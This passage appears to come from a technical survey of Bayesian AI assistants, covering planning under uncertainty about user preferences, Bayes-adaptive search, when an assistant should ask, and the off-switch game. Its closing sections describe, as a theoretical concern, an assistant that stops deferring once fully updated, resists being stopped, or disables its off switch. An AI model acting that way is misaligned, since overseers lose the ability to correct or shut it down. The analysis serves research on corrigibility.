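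The results for A1 and A2 are exact opposites, which Freedman and colleagues explain with a theorem. If the user would pick the same option from either set, then swapping the real and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain. The expected regret is therefore zero when both directions are equally likely, but losses and gains need not cancel for a designer whose errors always go the same way.

They suggest assuming a large option set, since this makes B3 less likely and A2 more likely. The main reason to do so is to avoid B3, because the average benefit in A2 was tiny. A large set also requires more computation, and it can turn a correct set into B2 by adding attractive options that the user never considered. In another simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that they had also rejected a path that avoided the lava without reaching the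 goal, and this one extra path led to a regret of 0.666.

B2 is probably worse in a long task than these figures suggest, because each simulated person gave only one demonstration. In the earlier example of the anchored art lover, which belongs to this class, the assistant repeated its mistake at every step.

If the assistant infers the option set along with θ, 100 sights give 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets that the user might have considered. De Peuter and Kaski's anchoring parameter reduces these to two, all the sights or only those close to the route. This makes the inference feasible, but it works only if one of the two sets is close to the one the user actually considered.

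Another approach is to use the person's past choices as the option set, because they must have considered whatever they once chose. Guevara proves that this gives the right estimates in the long run if the person follows the softmax rule and faces the same options, with the same values, every time. In simulations, five past choices were enough. The method suits a commuter who takes one of several buses each morning. It failed in the simulations when the options' attributes changed between choices. In the day trip, the attributes change at every step, because each new sight alters the route and the time left for other sights.

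## Planning with a posterior that will change

The assistant's best next action depends on its current posterior and on whether it will learn more about the user before the task ends.

### When the average reward is enough

Suppose the user has put away their phone and left the assistant to finish the trip alone. The assistant will learn nothing more about θ, so it can replace the whole posterior with one averaged reward function. For any plan it might follow,

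Σ_θ P(θ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R̄(sₜ, aₜ) ], where R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ P(θ) · R(s, a; θ)

The two sides are equal because the plan leads to the same states and actions whichever θ is true. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007. De Peuter and Kaski relied on the same idea when they let an assistant take over the trip and had it plan with rewards drawn from its posterior.

For example, suppose one slot is left, and the assistant thinks the user is an art lover with probability 0.6 and a park lover with probability 0.4. An art lover values a gallery at 10 and a garden at 0, a park lover values them the other way round, and both value a market at 7. The expected values of the gallery, garden and market are 6, 4 and 7, so the assistant should add the market, even though neither type of user would choose it first.

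Now suppose the trip has two slots, morning and afternoon, and the user sees the morning sight before the assistant fills the afternoon. They keep any sight that is worth something to them and delete any that isn't. If the assistant starts with a market, both types of user keep it, so the assistant learns nothing and adds another market, for a total of 14. If it starts with a gallery, an art lover keeps it and gets a second gallery, for a total of 20. A park lover deletes it and gets a garden, for a total of 10. The average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16.

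An assistant that planned with the average reward would value the gallery at 6 and the afternoon at 7, for a total of 13, and start with the market. Averaging no longer works because the afternoon sight depends on the user's reaction, which depends on θ.

### Looking ahead to later posteriors

*Bayes-adaptive planning* handles this by making the posterior part of the state. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, trace the idea to work on adaptive control from 1959 and 1960. In the form that Zhu and colleagues use, the value of an assistant's action a with h steps left is

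Q_h(s, b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, θ) · [ R(s, a, s′; θ) + γ · max_a′ Q_{h−1}(s′, b′, a′) ]

Here b is the current posterior, and b′ is the posterior the assistant would have after taking action a and seeing the state change to s′. The transition probability T depends on θ because it includes the user's reaction. If the user may be biased, the sum runs over pairs of θ and ψ. When no steps are left, the value is zero, or the user's value for the finished trip if the rewards come only at the end.

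For the morning gallery, the formula gives 0.6 · (10 + 10) + 0.4 · (0 + 10) = 16, as before. Replacing b′ with b gives 13. The formula contains no bonus for gathering information, so information counts only if it leads to better actions later. The result is the best possible for the assumed prior and user model, but it can't exceed what an assistant that already knew θ would achieve, which is 20 in this example.

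Planning is difficult because there are so many possible futures. In De Peuter and Kaski's city, the assistant can recommend adding or removing any of 100 sights, and the user can respond with about 100 different actions. That makes about 10,000 combinations for one step and 100 million for two, each with its own posterior.

### Tree search with root sampling

Guez and colleagues' algorithm, BAMCP, explores these futures by simulation and never computes a posterior inside the search. De Peuter and Kaski adapted it to an assistant that gives advice. Before each recommendation, their version works like this:

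1. Draw one θ and one ψ from the current posterior. This is *root sampling*, because the draw happens only at the root of the search tree.
2. Choose a piece of advice to try. The search prefers advice that has done well in earlier simulations, but also tries advice that it has rarely explored.
3. Simulate the reaction of a user with the drawn θ and ψ, and score it with that user's reward function. Continue down the tree with the same simulated user.
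4. On reaching the depth limit or a new part of the tree, estimate the value of whatever would follow.
5. Go back up the path and update the average score of each piece of advice tried on it.
6. Draw a new θ and ψ and repeat. When the simulations are finished, give the advice with the highest average.

In the second step, the search picks the advice a with the largest

Q(h, a) + c · √( ln N(h) / N(h, a) )

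where h is the simulated history so far, N counts visits and c sets how much the search explores. Each branch of the tree corresponds to a history, so the advice in the second round can depend on how the user reacted in the first.

The search does not need to apply Bayes' theorem because the tree sorts the simulated users by their reactions. Suppose an art lover would keep the morning gallery with probability 0.9 and a park lover with probability 0.2. Of 1,000 simulations that begin with the gallery, about 600 simulate an art lover and 400 a park lover. About 540 art lovers and 80 park lovers follow the branch for keeping the gallery, so art lovers make up 87 per cent of the simulations on that branch, the same figure that Bayes' theorem gives.

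Guez and colleagues prove that this holds at every node. Suppose the draws that reach a history follow the correct posterior. Each draw continues to the next history in proportion to the probability of the new observation under its θ, and this weighting is the Bayesian update. The proof requires that the search's choice of advice not depend on the drawn θ. Otherwise the assistant's own choices would count as evidence about θ, which is the error that CLIPS avoids.

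As the number of simulations grows, the estimated values converge to those of the best Bayes-adaptive plan, up to a small error from cutting off distant rewards. There is no useful bound on how many simulations this takes. In some tasks, the best plan lies in a part of the tree that looks poor at first, and the search can miss it for a long time.

In one of Guez and colleagues' tests, an agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with an unknown probability. Its posterior mean for that probability is 17/36, or about 0.47, so if it considered only the average reward, it would always take the 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.088 against 10.084, because the agent can continue if it goes well and stop if it doesn't. The algorithm converges slowly when the values are this close, but a wrong choice then loses very little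 reward.

In a standard maze with 264 states, BAMCP earned an average of 965 points, compared with 818 for the best earlier result. It drew each unknown quantity only when a simulation needed it, which made it 35 times as fast in that maze. On an infinite grid, BAMCP earned less when Guez and colleagues gave it the wrong prior, because a planner that accounts for future posteriors still starts from its prior.

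These tests involved unknown environments with known rewards, which *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes is common in Bayesian reinforcement learning. De Peuter and Kaski needed to draw the reward function as well, because the assistant doesn't know the user's preferences. They rejected Thompson sampling, a simpler method that draws one θ and acts as if it were true, because its behaviour varies too much from one draw to the next. Root sampling averages over many draws before the assistant gives any advice.

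Their assistant ran 750,000 simulations per recommendation and looked two recommendations ahead. Spread evenly over the 10,000 combinations of advice and reaction, that would be 75 simulations each, fewer than the 100 pieces of advice available at the next step. The search ran more simulations on promising advice. To save time, it drew from only 100 of the assistant's 1,024 particles, so the search tree couldn't include a user profile missing from those 100.

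### Two shortcuts

An assistant can save computation by planning only for the most probable θ. With one slot left, it would then add the gallery, which is worth 6 on average, instead of the market, which is worth 7, because it ignores the 40 per cent chance that the gallery is worth nothing.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) analyses this loss for systems in which a person shares control with a machine that chooses how much to help, from 0 to 1. If the benefit changes smoothly with the amount of help, the loss is quadratic. For example, if the ideal amount is 0.9 for one goal and 0.3 for another, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the penalty for a mismatch is its square, the best compromise is 0.66. Helping at 0.9 instead raises the expected penalty by 0.24², or about 0.06. The loss disappears if every goal calls for the same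 amount of help. In the trip, the options are separate sights, so a small change in the posterior can change which sight is the best choice.

The other shortcut keeps the whole posterior for the present step, but assumes that the assistant will know θ from the next step on. Researchers call it QMDP. It values an action at

Σ_θ b(θ) · Q(s, a; θ)

where Q(s, a; θ) assumes that the assistant knows θ after this action. In the two-slot trip, the market comes to 7 + 10 = 17 and the gallery to 6 + 10 = 16. The assistant starts with the market and then discovers that it has learned nothing. Because QMDP treats the information as free, it never gives up anything to get it.

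| Method | Morning sight | Predicted total | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | market | 14 | 14 |
| Most probable θ | gallery | 20 | 16 |
| Certainty after one step | market | 17 | 14 |
| Bayes-adaptive | gallery | 16 | 16 |

Planning for the most probable θ gives the right morning sight here by luck. It reaches 16 only because the assistant updates its posterior when the user deletes the gallery.

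If the user were going to announce their tastes at lunch anyway, QMDP would be right that the market is the best start and that the trip is worth 17. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that QMDP is also exact in the class of games where signalling works perfectly, such as their block-building game. The user's first move in that game reveals the goal without losing any reward, so QMDP solves the full game. They describe QMDP's assumption as optimistic in general, and their proof requires a user who signals without error.

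### When proposals are hard to evaluate

The gallery example assumed that a user deletes a sight only because they don't want it. Zhu and colleagues study a problem they call proposal-based sequential assistance (ProSE), in which an assistant proposes changes to a design. A user may reject a change because they don't want it or because it takes too much effort to check.

The assistant proposes a new state s̃. If the user accepts, s̃ becomes the current state, and otherwise nothing changes. The only reward is the user's value V for the final state. The probability of acceptance is

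P(accept | s, s̃, θ, ψ) = σ( β · [ V(s̃; θ) − V(s; θ) − ρ · g(d(s, s̃)) ] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The distance d measures how much the proposal changes, g turns that distance into a burden, and ρ sets how strongly the burden weighs against the proposal. The bias parameters ψ are ρ and β. The formula comes from the same trade-off between usefulness and mental effort that produced the softmax rule, except that the user's default is now to reject, and more strongly the larger the change. Zhu and colleagues base this on research showing that people's preference for the status quo grows with the size of a change. They did not fit the formula to data from real users.

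An assistant that takes every rejection as a sign of dislike will therefore wrongly conclude that the user dislikes good but complicated proposals.

Zhu and colleagues then ask which proposals reveal the most about ρ. They measure this with Fisher information, which is high when a small change in ρ would noticeably change the odds of acceptance:

I(d) = β² · g(d)² · p · (1 − p)

where p is the probability of acceptance. The table works this out for β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d², the values they use in an illustration. Here d is the number of sights a proposal changes, and each change improves the trip by 1.

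| Sights changed | Gain | Penalty | Probability of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.02 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | under 0.001 | 0.3 |

Changing two sights gives the highest expected gain, 2 × 0.50 = 1. Changing three gives the most information about ρ, although the user will probably reject it.

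Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative proposal is always more likely to be rejected than accepted, provided that the penalty keeps growing and eventually far outgrows the gain. At distance zero there is no burden, so the response says nothing about ρ. At very large distances the user almost certainly rejects, so the response is again uninformative. The peak must therefore lie somewhere in between, and two cases remain to be ruled out:

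- Suppose acceptance were more likely than rejection at the peak. At some greater distance the probability of acceptance falls to exactly 1/2. There p · (1 − p) is as large as it can be, and g is larger too, so that proposal would be more informative, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose the probability at the peak were exactly 1/2. A slightly larger distance would leave p · (1 − p) almost unchanged while g² went on rising, so the information would still be increasing, which is also a contradiction.

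The theorem covers only information about ρ, and a different proposal may reveal the most about the user's taste in sights. The theorem also doesn't imply that the assistant should seek rejections. Zhu and colleagues point out that the expected change in the posterior limits the value of learning from a response, and even a large change has no value if the assistant would make the same proposals anyway. However, an assistant that always makes the proposal the user is most likely to accept may never find out how large a proposed change this user can handle.

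### The corridor and the probe

Zhu and colleagues tested these ideas with a planner called ProSE-Plan, which uses the Bayes-adaptive formula to look two proposals ahead. It keeps an exact posterior over a grid of possible users. The simulated users followed the acceptance formula exactly, and each result is an average over 200 runs.

In the corridor task, a two-step corridor leads to four branches of four steps each. The user wants to reach the end of one branch, and the assistant has five proposals to get them there. In the main setting, each corridor step is worth 0.75, each step along the right branch is worth 2, and each step along a wrong branch is worth −3. The penalty is ρ times the square of the distance, with ρ = 0.30.

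Suppose the assistant proposes jumping from the start to the right goal, six steps away. The gain is 9.5 and the penalty 10.8, so with β = 1 the user accepts with probability 0.21. If the assistant first proposes a point halfway along the right branch, the user accepts with probability 0.67, and then accepts a second proposal to go the rest of the way with probability 0.94, so the user reaches the goal in two proposals with probability of about 0.63.

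| Method | Reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Highest expected value, ignoring difficulty | 0% |
| One step ahead, average user's ρ | 20.0% |
| One step ahead, inferring this user's ρ | 21.5% |
| ProSE-Plan | 51.5% |
| Two steps ahead, posterior held fixed | 76.5% |
| Two steps ahead, knowing θ, ρ and β | 99.0% |

Both one-step planners kept proposing the distant goals, and users rejected nearly all of these proposals. ProSE-Plan's first proposals were four steps away. By the fourth proposal, the distance had dropped to about two steps, and users accepted 66 per cent of these fourth proposals.

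ProSE-Plan's advantage over one-step planning depended on the setting. At ρ = 0.18, it did no better than the stronger one-step planner, because users could evaluate distant proposals easily enough. One-step planners also became competitive when the shared corridor was worth more.

The fixed-posterior planner also looked two proposals ahead, but it planned as if the first response would not change its posterior. It still updated the posterior after each real response. It beat ProSE-Plan by 25 percentage points, so the advantage over one-step planning in this task came from looking further ahead. Anticipating the change in the posterior seems to have hurt performance.

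Zhu and colleagues say that planning for informative responses is partly redundant because proposals in this task produce them anyway. That could explain a tie, but hardly such a large deficit. ProSE-Plan may have done worse because it looked only two proposals ahead in a task with five. Another possible cause is that every test user had ρ = 0.30, near the top of the assistant's grid, which ran from 0.01 to 0.36. Even an exact Bayes-adaptive planner does best only on average over its prior, so it may do worse with one particular kind of user.

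The probe task isolates the benefit of planning to learn. It has two goals, each with a probe point on the way, and the assistant has two proposals. The user's preferred goal is worth 5 and the other goal is worth 4. The probe on the way to the preferred goal is worth 1, and the other probe is worth −3.

With ρ = 0.5 and β = 1, a user accepts the right goal with probability 0.95 and the wrong one with probability 0.88, so accepting a goal reveals almost nothing about which they prefer. They accept the right probe with probability 0.62 and the wrong one with probability 0.03. Accepting a probe favours the corresponding goal by about 21 to 1, and rejecting it favours the other by about 2.6 to 1. A wrong first goal is hard to undo because the right one is then four steps away, and the user would accept that move only about one time in a thousand.

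ProSE-Plan started with a probe in every run and reached the preferred goal in 81.5 per cent of them. The planner with a fixed posterior never used a probe and succeeded in 55.5 per cent, about the same as the one-step planner's 55.0 per cent. ProSE-Plan and the fixed-posterior planner both looked two steps ahead, so the difference between them came from ProSE-Plan anticipating how the first response would change the posterior.

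Value improved much less than success, averaging 4.73 against 4.54, because the wrong goal was still worth 4. When Zhu and colleagues raised the value of the wrong probe from −3 to −1, its rejection gave the assistant less information. ProSE-Plan then stopped using probes and lost most of its advantage.

The method is also hard to scale. The corridor has 18 possible proposals at each step and 1,152 combinations of goal, ρ and β, so looking two steps ahead takes about 1.5 million terms. With the same 1,152 combinations, a trip assistant that could change any one or two of 100 sights would have 5,050 possible proposals at each step and need more than 100 billion terms.

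### What theory can guarantee

Finding the best plan can be extremely hard even when θ stays fixed and the assistant knows how the user behaves under each goal. Fern and Tadepalli prove in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that this problem is PSPACE-complete when the goal is hidden and the number of steps is limited, even if every action has a predictable result. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as any in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for them.

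Planning is easier when the user accepts the assistant's action whenever it helps and can easily ignore it otherwise. Fern and Tadepalli show that in this case a planner that looks only one step ahead loses little compared with an assistant that knows the goal. Its total expected loss is at most the entropy of the prior, which measures the assistant's initial uncertainty. For a million equally likely goals, this bound is about 20 bits, and it does not grow with the length of the task. The guarantee doesn't cover the corridor task, where users often rejected the proposal that would have helped them most, and the one-step planners failed.

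*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives guarantees for a different problem, in which the user's preferences can change. In each round:

1. The user learns their current θ and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action, but not θ, and replies.
3. Both receive the same reward, which the assistant can see.

The user and the assistant have to develop a convention in which the user's actions indicate θ and the assistant replies accordingly. The paper compares their total reward with what they would have earned from the best fixed convention, chosen in hindsight. With 20 possible preferences, 5 user actions and 10 replies, there are about 10¹⁹ possible conventions.

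The paper's algorithms run in polynomial time and guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best convention's reward, minus a total shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Reducing the average shortfall per round to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code in advance, the shortfall grows roughly as √T, and the same reduction takes 100 times as many rounds. The algorithms work because each new reply adds less when the assistant already has many good ones. But the guarantee also requires the user to follow a specified algorithm, which people using a trip planner are unlikely to do.

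No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63 per cent with a shortfall that grows this slowly, unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which the day trip can illustrate. Suppose the user can press one of three buttons, and the assistant assigns a ready-made tour to each. To please as many kinds of user as possible, it must choose the three tours that together cover the most tastes. Guaranteeing more than 63 per cent of the best possible coverage is NP-hard.

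The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game starts. If an adversary can choose each new θ after seeing how the players have behaved, the shortfall from the best convention can grow in proportion to T. In some games with three user actions and at least four possible preferences, the players lose at least a quarter of the maximum reward per round on average.

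In the repeated game, θ may change between rounds, so only the convention carries over. In a day trip, θ stays the same, so one choice can inform every later recommendation. The paper leaves long interactions with a fixed θ as an open problem.

Its hardness proof applies to a single round only when the user's and the assistant's policies must be designed together. If the user's policy is already known, the assistant can easily find the best reply to each action by computing the posterior and picking the reply with the highest average reward, because there are no later steps to plan for. With a known user, the hardness that Fern and Tadepalli prove comes from having many steps, where each action can change what the assistant learns before the next.

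## When uncertainty should make the assistant ask or wait

Asking the user a question is one of the actions available to the assistant, so a Bayes-adaptive planner that looked far enough ahead would work out when to ask. Few assistants have the computing power for that much search. A designer can instead consider each decision separately and calculate how much the user's answer would be worth.

### The value of asking

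Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse the simplest decision of this kind. They wanted to know when a robot would let a person switch it off, but their calculation applies to any proposal that a user can reject. The assistant has one action in mind, which is worth U to the user. The user knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. If the assistant acts without consulting the user, the result is worth U, and if it does nothing, the result is worth 0. If it asks, the result is worth U when the user approves and 0 when they refuse. Writing p(U) for the probability that the user approves,

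value of asking = E[ p(U) · U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

The first term is the average result of letting the user decide. The second is the best the assistant can do alone.

Now suppose the user never errs, and approves exactly when U is at least zero. The formula becomes

value of asking = min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

If the assistant would otherwise act, asking avoids the losses from actions the user refuses. If it would otherwise do nothing, asking adds the benefits of actions the user approves. Neither gain can be negative, which proves the theorem that, with a user who never errs, asking is never worse than acting or doing nothing. Asking is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

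In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice outright or ask her first. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18, which is 8 more than booking outright. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is already 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking adds only 0.5.

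The same thing happens with a bell-shaped belief. If U has a mean of 1, the value of asking is about 0.004 when the standard deviation is 0.5, 0.08 when it is 1, and 0.40 when it is 2. If interrupting the user lowers utility by 0.1, the assistant should ask only when the standard deviation is 2.

Someone has to choose the penalty for asking. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that if messages carry any penalty, an assistant with no uncertainty will never ask, even if the user is perfectly rational. They conclude that a user who wants to remain able to stop the assistant should not penalise its questions. But if questions carry no penalty and the user never errs, then by the theorem the assistant should ask whenever it has any doubt, including in the case where the answer is worth 0.004.

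The assistant also needs a posterior of about the right width. If an approximation gives a standard deviation of 1 when the correct figure is 2, the assistant will skip a question worth 0.40 because it seems worth only 0.08. The opposite mistake does less harm here, since the assistant gives up 0.1 for an answer worth 0.08. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty does more harm when the assistant must first decide which of several actions to propose. An assistant that discounts its evidence about the user is more likely to propose the wrong action. In their simulations, the user did best when the assistant's uncertainty matched the correct posterior.

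### A ticket with no refund

This example reuses the art lover, park lover and saver, with equal priors and β = 1 for unprompted choices. The assistant can buy a non-refundable garden ticket worth −1 to an art lover, 3 to a park lover and −2 to a saver. As before, the user adds a garden and then a market. The last two rows show what happens if the user keeps adding markets.

| Choices so far | Posterior (art lover, park lover, saver) | Entropy in bits | Value of asking, no errors in the answer | Value of asking, β = 1 for the answer |
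|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| garden | 0.08, 0.60, 0.32 | 1.26 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| garden, market | 0.04, 0.31, 0.65 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| garden, two markets | 0.01, 0.10, 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| garden, three markets | under 0.01, 0.03, 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.15 |

After the first choice, buying the ticket is worth 1.07 on average. Asking first avoids an expected loss of 0.08 from buying it for art lovers and 0.64 from buying it for savers, so asking adds 0.72 if the answer is error-free. After the second choice, the ticket is worth −0.43 on average, so an assistant that couldn't ask wouldn't buy it. Asking at that point gives the user a 0.31 chance of getting something worth 3, which adds 0.92.

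The second choice reduced the entropy of the posterior but made asking more valuable. Entropy measures uncertainty about the user's type, but the assistant needs to know only whether the user wants the ticket. If all three types wanted it, asking would have no value, whatever the entropy. Dividing art lovers into painting lovers and sculpture lovers would raise the entropy, but it would not change the value of asking as long as both disliked gardens equally.

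The value of asking also depends on the ticket being nonrefundable. Suppose the user would always return an unwanted ticket, and the trouble of returning it counted as a loss of 0.2. After the first choice, buying the ticket and letting the user return it if it is unwanted would be worth 1.71, and the value of asking would fall from 0.72 to 0.08. An assistant should therefore ask more often about decisions that are hard to undo.

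The assistant could also wait for the user's next choice. If that is another choice between a gallery, a garden and a market, seeing it before deciding on the ticket is worth about 0.09 after the first garden. Asking is worth much more, 0.72, but it interrupts the user. The assistant can still ask after waiting, so the best plan depends on how much an interruption subtracts from the plan's value. If it subtracts 0.5, asking at once is worth 1.29, while waiting one step and then asking only if it is still worthwhile is worth 1.32. Waiting is better here because a second garden would lower the value of asking to 0.46, so the assistant would buy the ticket without asking. If an interruption subtracts 0.3, the assistant would ask whatever the user did next, so waiting gains nothing. Waiting helps when the next choice might make the question unnecessary and the ticket will still be on sale.

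These calculations count only the decision about the ticket. The user's answer also helps the assistant choose which sights to recommend later, as the probes did in Zhu and colleagues' task, so on a long trip a question is often worth more than the one-step formula implies.

### When the user may answer wrongly

The last column of the table assumes that the user answers by the softmax rule with β = 1. Under this rule, a saver accepts the ticket by mistake with probability 0.12. After three markets, the assistant is 97 per cent sure that the user is a saver, and asking a question does more harm than good even if asking carries no penalty.

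For an erring user and a normal belief about U, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

value of asking = v · E[ p′(U) ] − |m| · P(override)

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the belief, and p′(U) is how fast the probability of approval rises with U. An override is an answer that goes against what the assistant would have done alone. The first term is the benefit from overrides being related to U, and the second is the loss they would cause if they were unrelated to it. With m = 1 and β = 1, the value of asking is 0.178 − 0.303 = −0.125 at a standard deviation of 1 and 0.562 − 0.352 = 0.210 at a standard deviation of 2. The more the user errs, the more uncertain the assistant must be before it should ask.

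An assistant that is certain of U should defer only to a user who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is certain of its task, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

Neither bell-shaped beliefs nor softmax errors are essential. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief, and describe the user by how often they are right about good proposals and how often about bad ones. Let G be the assistant's expected gain from good outcomes and L its expected loss from bad ones, both weighted by their probabilities. Asking is then better than acting when

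L · P(user stops a bad action) > G · P(user blocks a good action)

Their published rule for this comparison omits a term, and an assistant that followed it literally would never choose to act. The inequality above follows from the expected values in their proof.

After the first choice in the trip, L is 0.72 and G is 1.79. If the user stops every bad purchase, asking is therefore better than buying without asking unless the user also refuses more than about 40 per cent of good ones. If the user says yes to everything, asking has the same result as buying without asking. The rule assumes that errors don't depend on the stakes, so it slightly undervalues asking a softmax user, who errs less when more is at stake. For the first choice, it puts the value of asking at 0.53 instead of 0.54.

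The assistant may also misunderstand a correct answer. Neth considers a noisy channel between Alice and Rob that sometimes turns a "yes" into a "no" or the reverse. In the second hotel example, asking and then acting on the answer Rob hears is better than booking outright only if the chance of mishearing is below about 1.2 per cent. Above that, Rob would do best to book even after hearing "no".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a well-known result that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Under certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, because they can always ignore it. Neth's example shows where the comparison fails. Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, since he can ignore what she says, but he gives up that option if he obeys her.

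### Rules for deciding when to ask

An assistant that follows the *expected-value rule* asks when the value of asking exceeds the burden of interrupting the user. This is the best rule for a single decision if the posterior, the user model and the estimate of that burden are all correct. However, it gives a rare, serious mistake the same weight as frequent small ones with the same expected loss, and a designer may want the assistant to be more careful about serious mistakes.

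*Risk-averse* rules look at the bad end of the posterior. Brown and colleagues apply one to a robot that learns from demonstrations:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior.
2. Find the best plan for the most probable one.
3. For each state and each sampled reward function, calculate how much the user would lose if the robot followed that plan instead of the best plan for that reward function.
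4. In each state, sort the losses and take a high percentile, such as the 95th. This is the *value at risk*.
5. Ask the user what to do in the state where the value at risk is highest, then update the posterior.
6. Repeat until the highest value at risk falls below a chosen safety threshold.

In the ticket example, after two markets the assistant guesses that the user is most likely a saver, so it plans not to buy. There is still a 10 per cent chance that the user loves parks and would lose 3, so the value at risk at the 95th percentile is 3. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.5, an assistant using the expected-value rule would no longer ask, because the answer is worth only 0.31. An assistant with a safety threshold of 1 would still ask.

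After three markets, the chance of that loss is 3 per cent and the value at risk falls to zero. It would be zero even if the ticket were worth 100 to a park lover, although the value of asking would then be about 1.9, assuming an error-free answer. Value at risk does not measure the size of losses beyond the chosen percentile, so a designer worried about very rare disasters needs a stricter percentile or a different measure.

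Brown and colleagues compared their risk-based rule with one that has the robot ask wherever the posterior leaves the best action most uncertain. In one small grid, the robot didn't know how the user felt about squares of several colours. It asked the same first question under both rules. Under the uncertainty-based rule, it then asked about another starting square near the blue region, but every route from there crossed blue, so the answer couldn't help it avoid blue. Under the risk-based rule, it asked about a square next to a yellow square that it could avoid. In larger random grids, the risk-based rule also reduced the robot's losses faster.

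They also tried questions in which the robot showed a path and the user marked its good and bad parts. A method that maximised information about the reward function reduced losses more per question than the risk-based rule. But it took 866 seconds to choose each question, which is too slow for someone planning a trip, while the risk-based rule took 0.01 seconds.

Other forms of risk aversion can discourage asking. Neth cites decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and others that replace a single probability with a range. Under both kinds, an agent sometimes does better by its own standards by refusing free information, because the information might mislead it. An assistant that judged every option by its worst possible result would never ask our user about the ticket, because a saver might say yes by mistake and lose 2, while doing nothing carries no risk of loss.

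A third approach is to *give advice that the user can refuse*, which combines a question with an offer of help. If the user would otherwise carry on with their own plan, the assistant should compare its proposal with that plan, not with doing nothing. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish three ways to choose what to recommend:

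- The "natural" strategy picks the proposal with the highest expected improvement, assuming the user will recognise an improvement when they see it.
- The "corporate" strategy picks the proposal that the user is most likely to accept.
- The "collaborative" strategy picks the proposal with the best expected result after allowing for the user's mistakes.

Suppose one sight is worth 1 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to 60 per cent of users and −2 to the rest. The alternative is worth 0, and β = 1. Users accept the first with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.62, so the corporate strategy recommends the first. But recommending the first is worth 0.73 on average and recommending the second is worth 1.62, so the other two strategies recommend the second. Judging an assistant by its acceptance rate therefore rewards the corporate strategy. Benavoli and colleagues called it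 "corporate" because it leads to many messages, which companies that charge by use profit from.

The most cautious approach is to defer by default. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study an assistant that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. An assistant that follows every order can do no better than the user's own decisions. If the user sometimes errs, an assistant with a correct model can do better by inferring θ and occasionally disobeying. Milli and colleagues still want assistants to err on the side of obedience for now, because the assistants' models of people will be wrong. They propose a trial period in which the assistant obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain the orders.

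### Deference that fades

Under all of these rules except permanent obedience, the assistant defers less as it learns. In the ticket example, the value of asking a user with β = 1 falls from 0.71 to 0.08 and then to −0.15 as the user keeps adding markets. Milli and colleagues prove that, in tasks where each step is independent of the last, an assistant whose estimate of θ converges to the truth ends up following the user's orders only when they are the best ones available. If the user never errs, the best assistant always obeys, because each order is optimal under every θ that the assistant still considers possible.

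Supporters of assistance games hope that an assistant will let people stop it because it is uncertain about what they want. But the assistant can reduce its uncertainty by watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may also resist being stopped earlier, since it expects to do more for the user after it has finished learning. Critics of assistance games call this problem *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an argument by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, against the approach of CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

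Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the assistant can learn about U only from the user's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Giving the assistant uncertainty that it can never resolve doesn't help. It would plan with the average reward and learn nothing from a user's objection.

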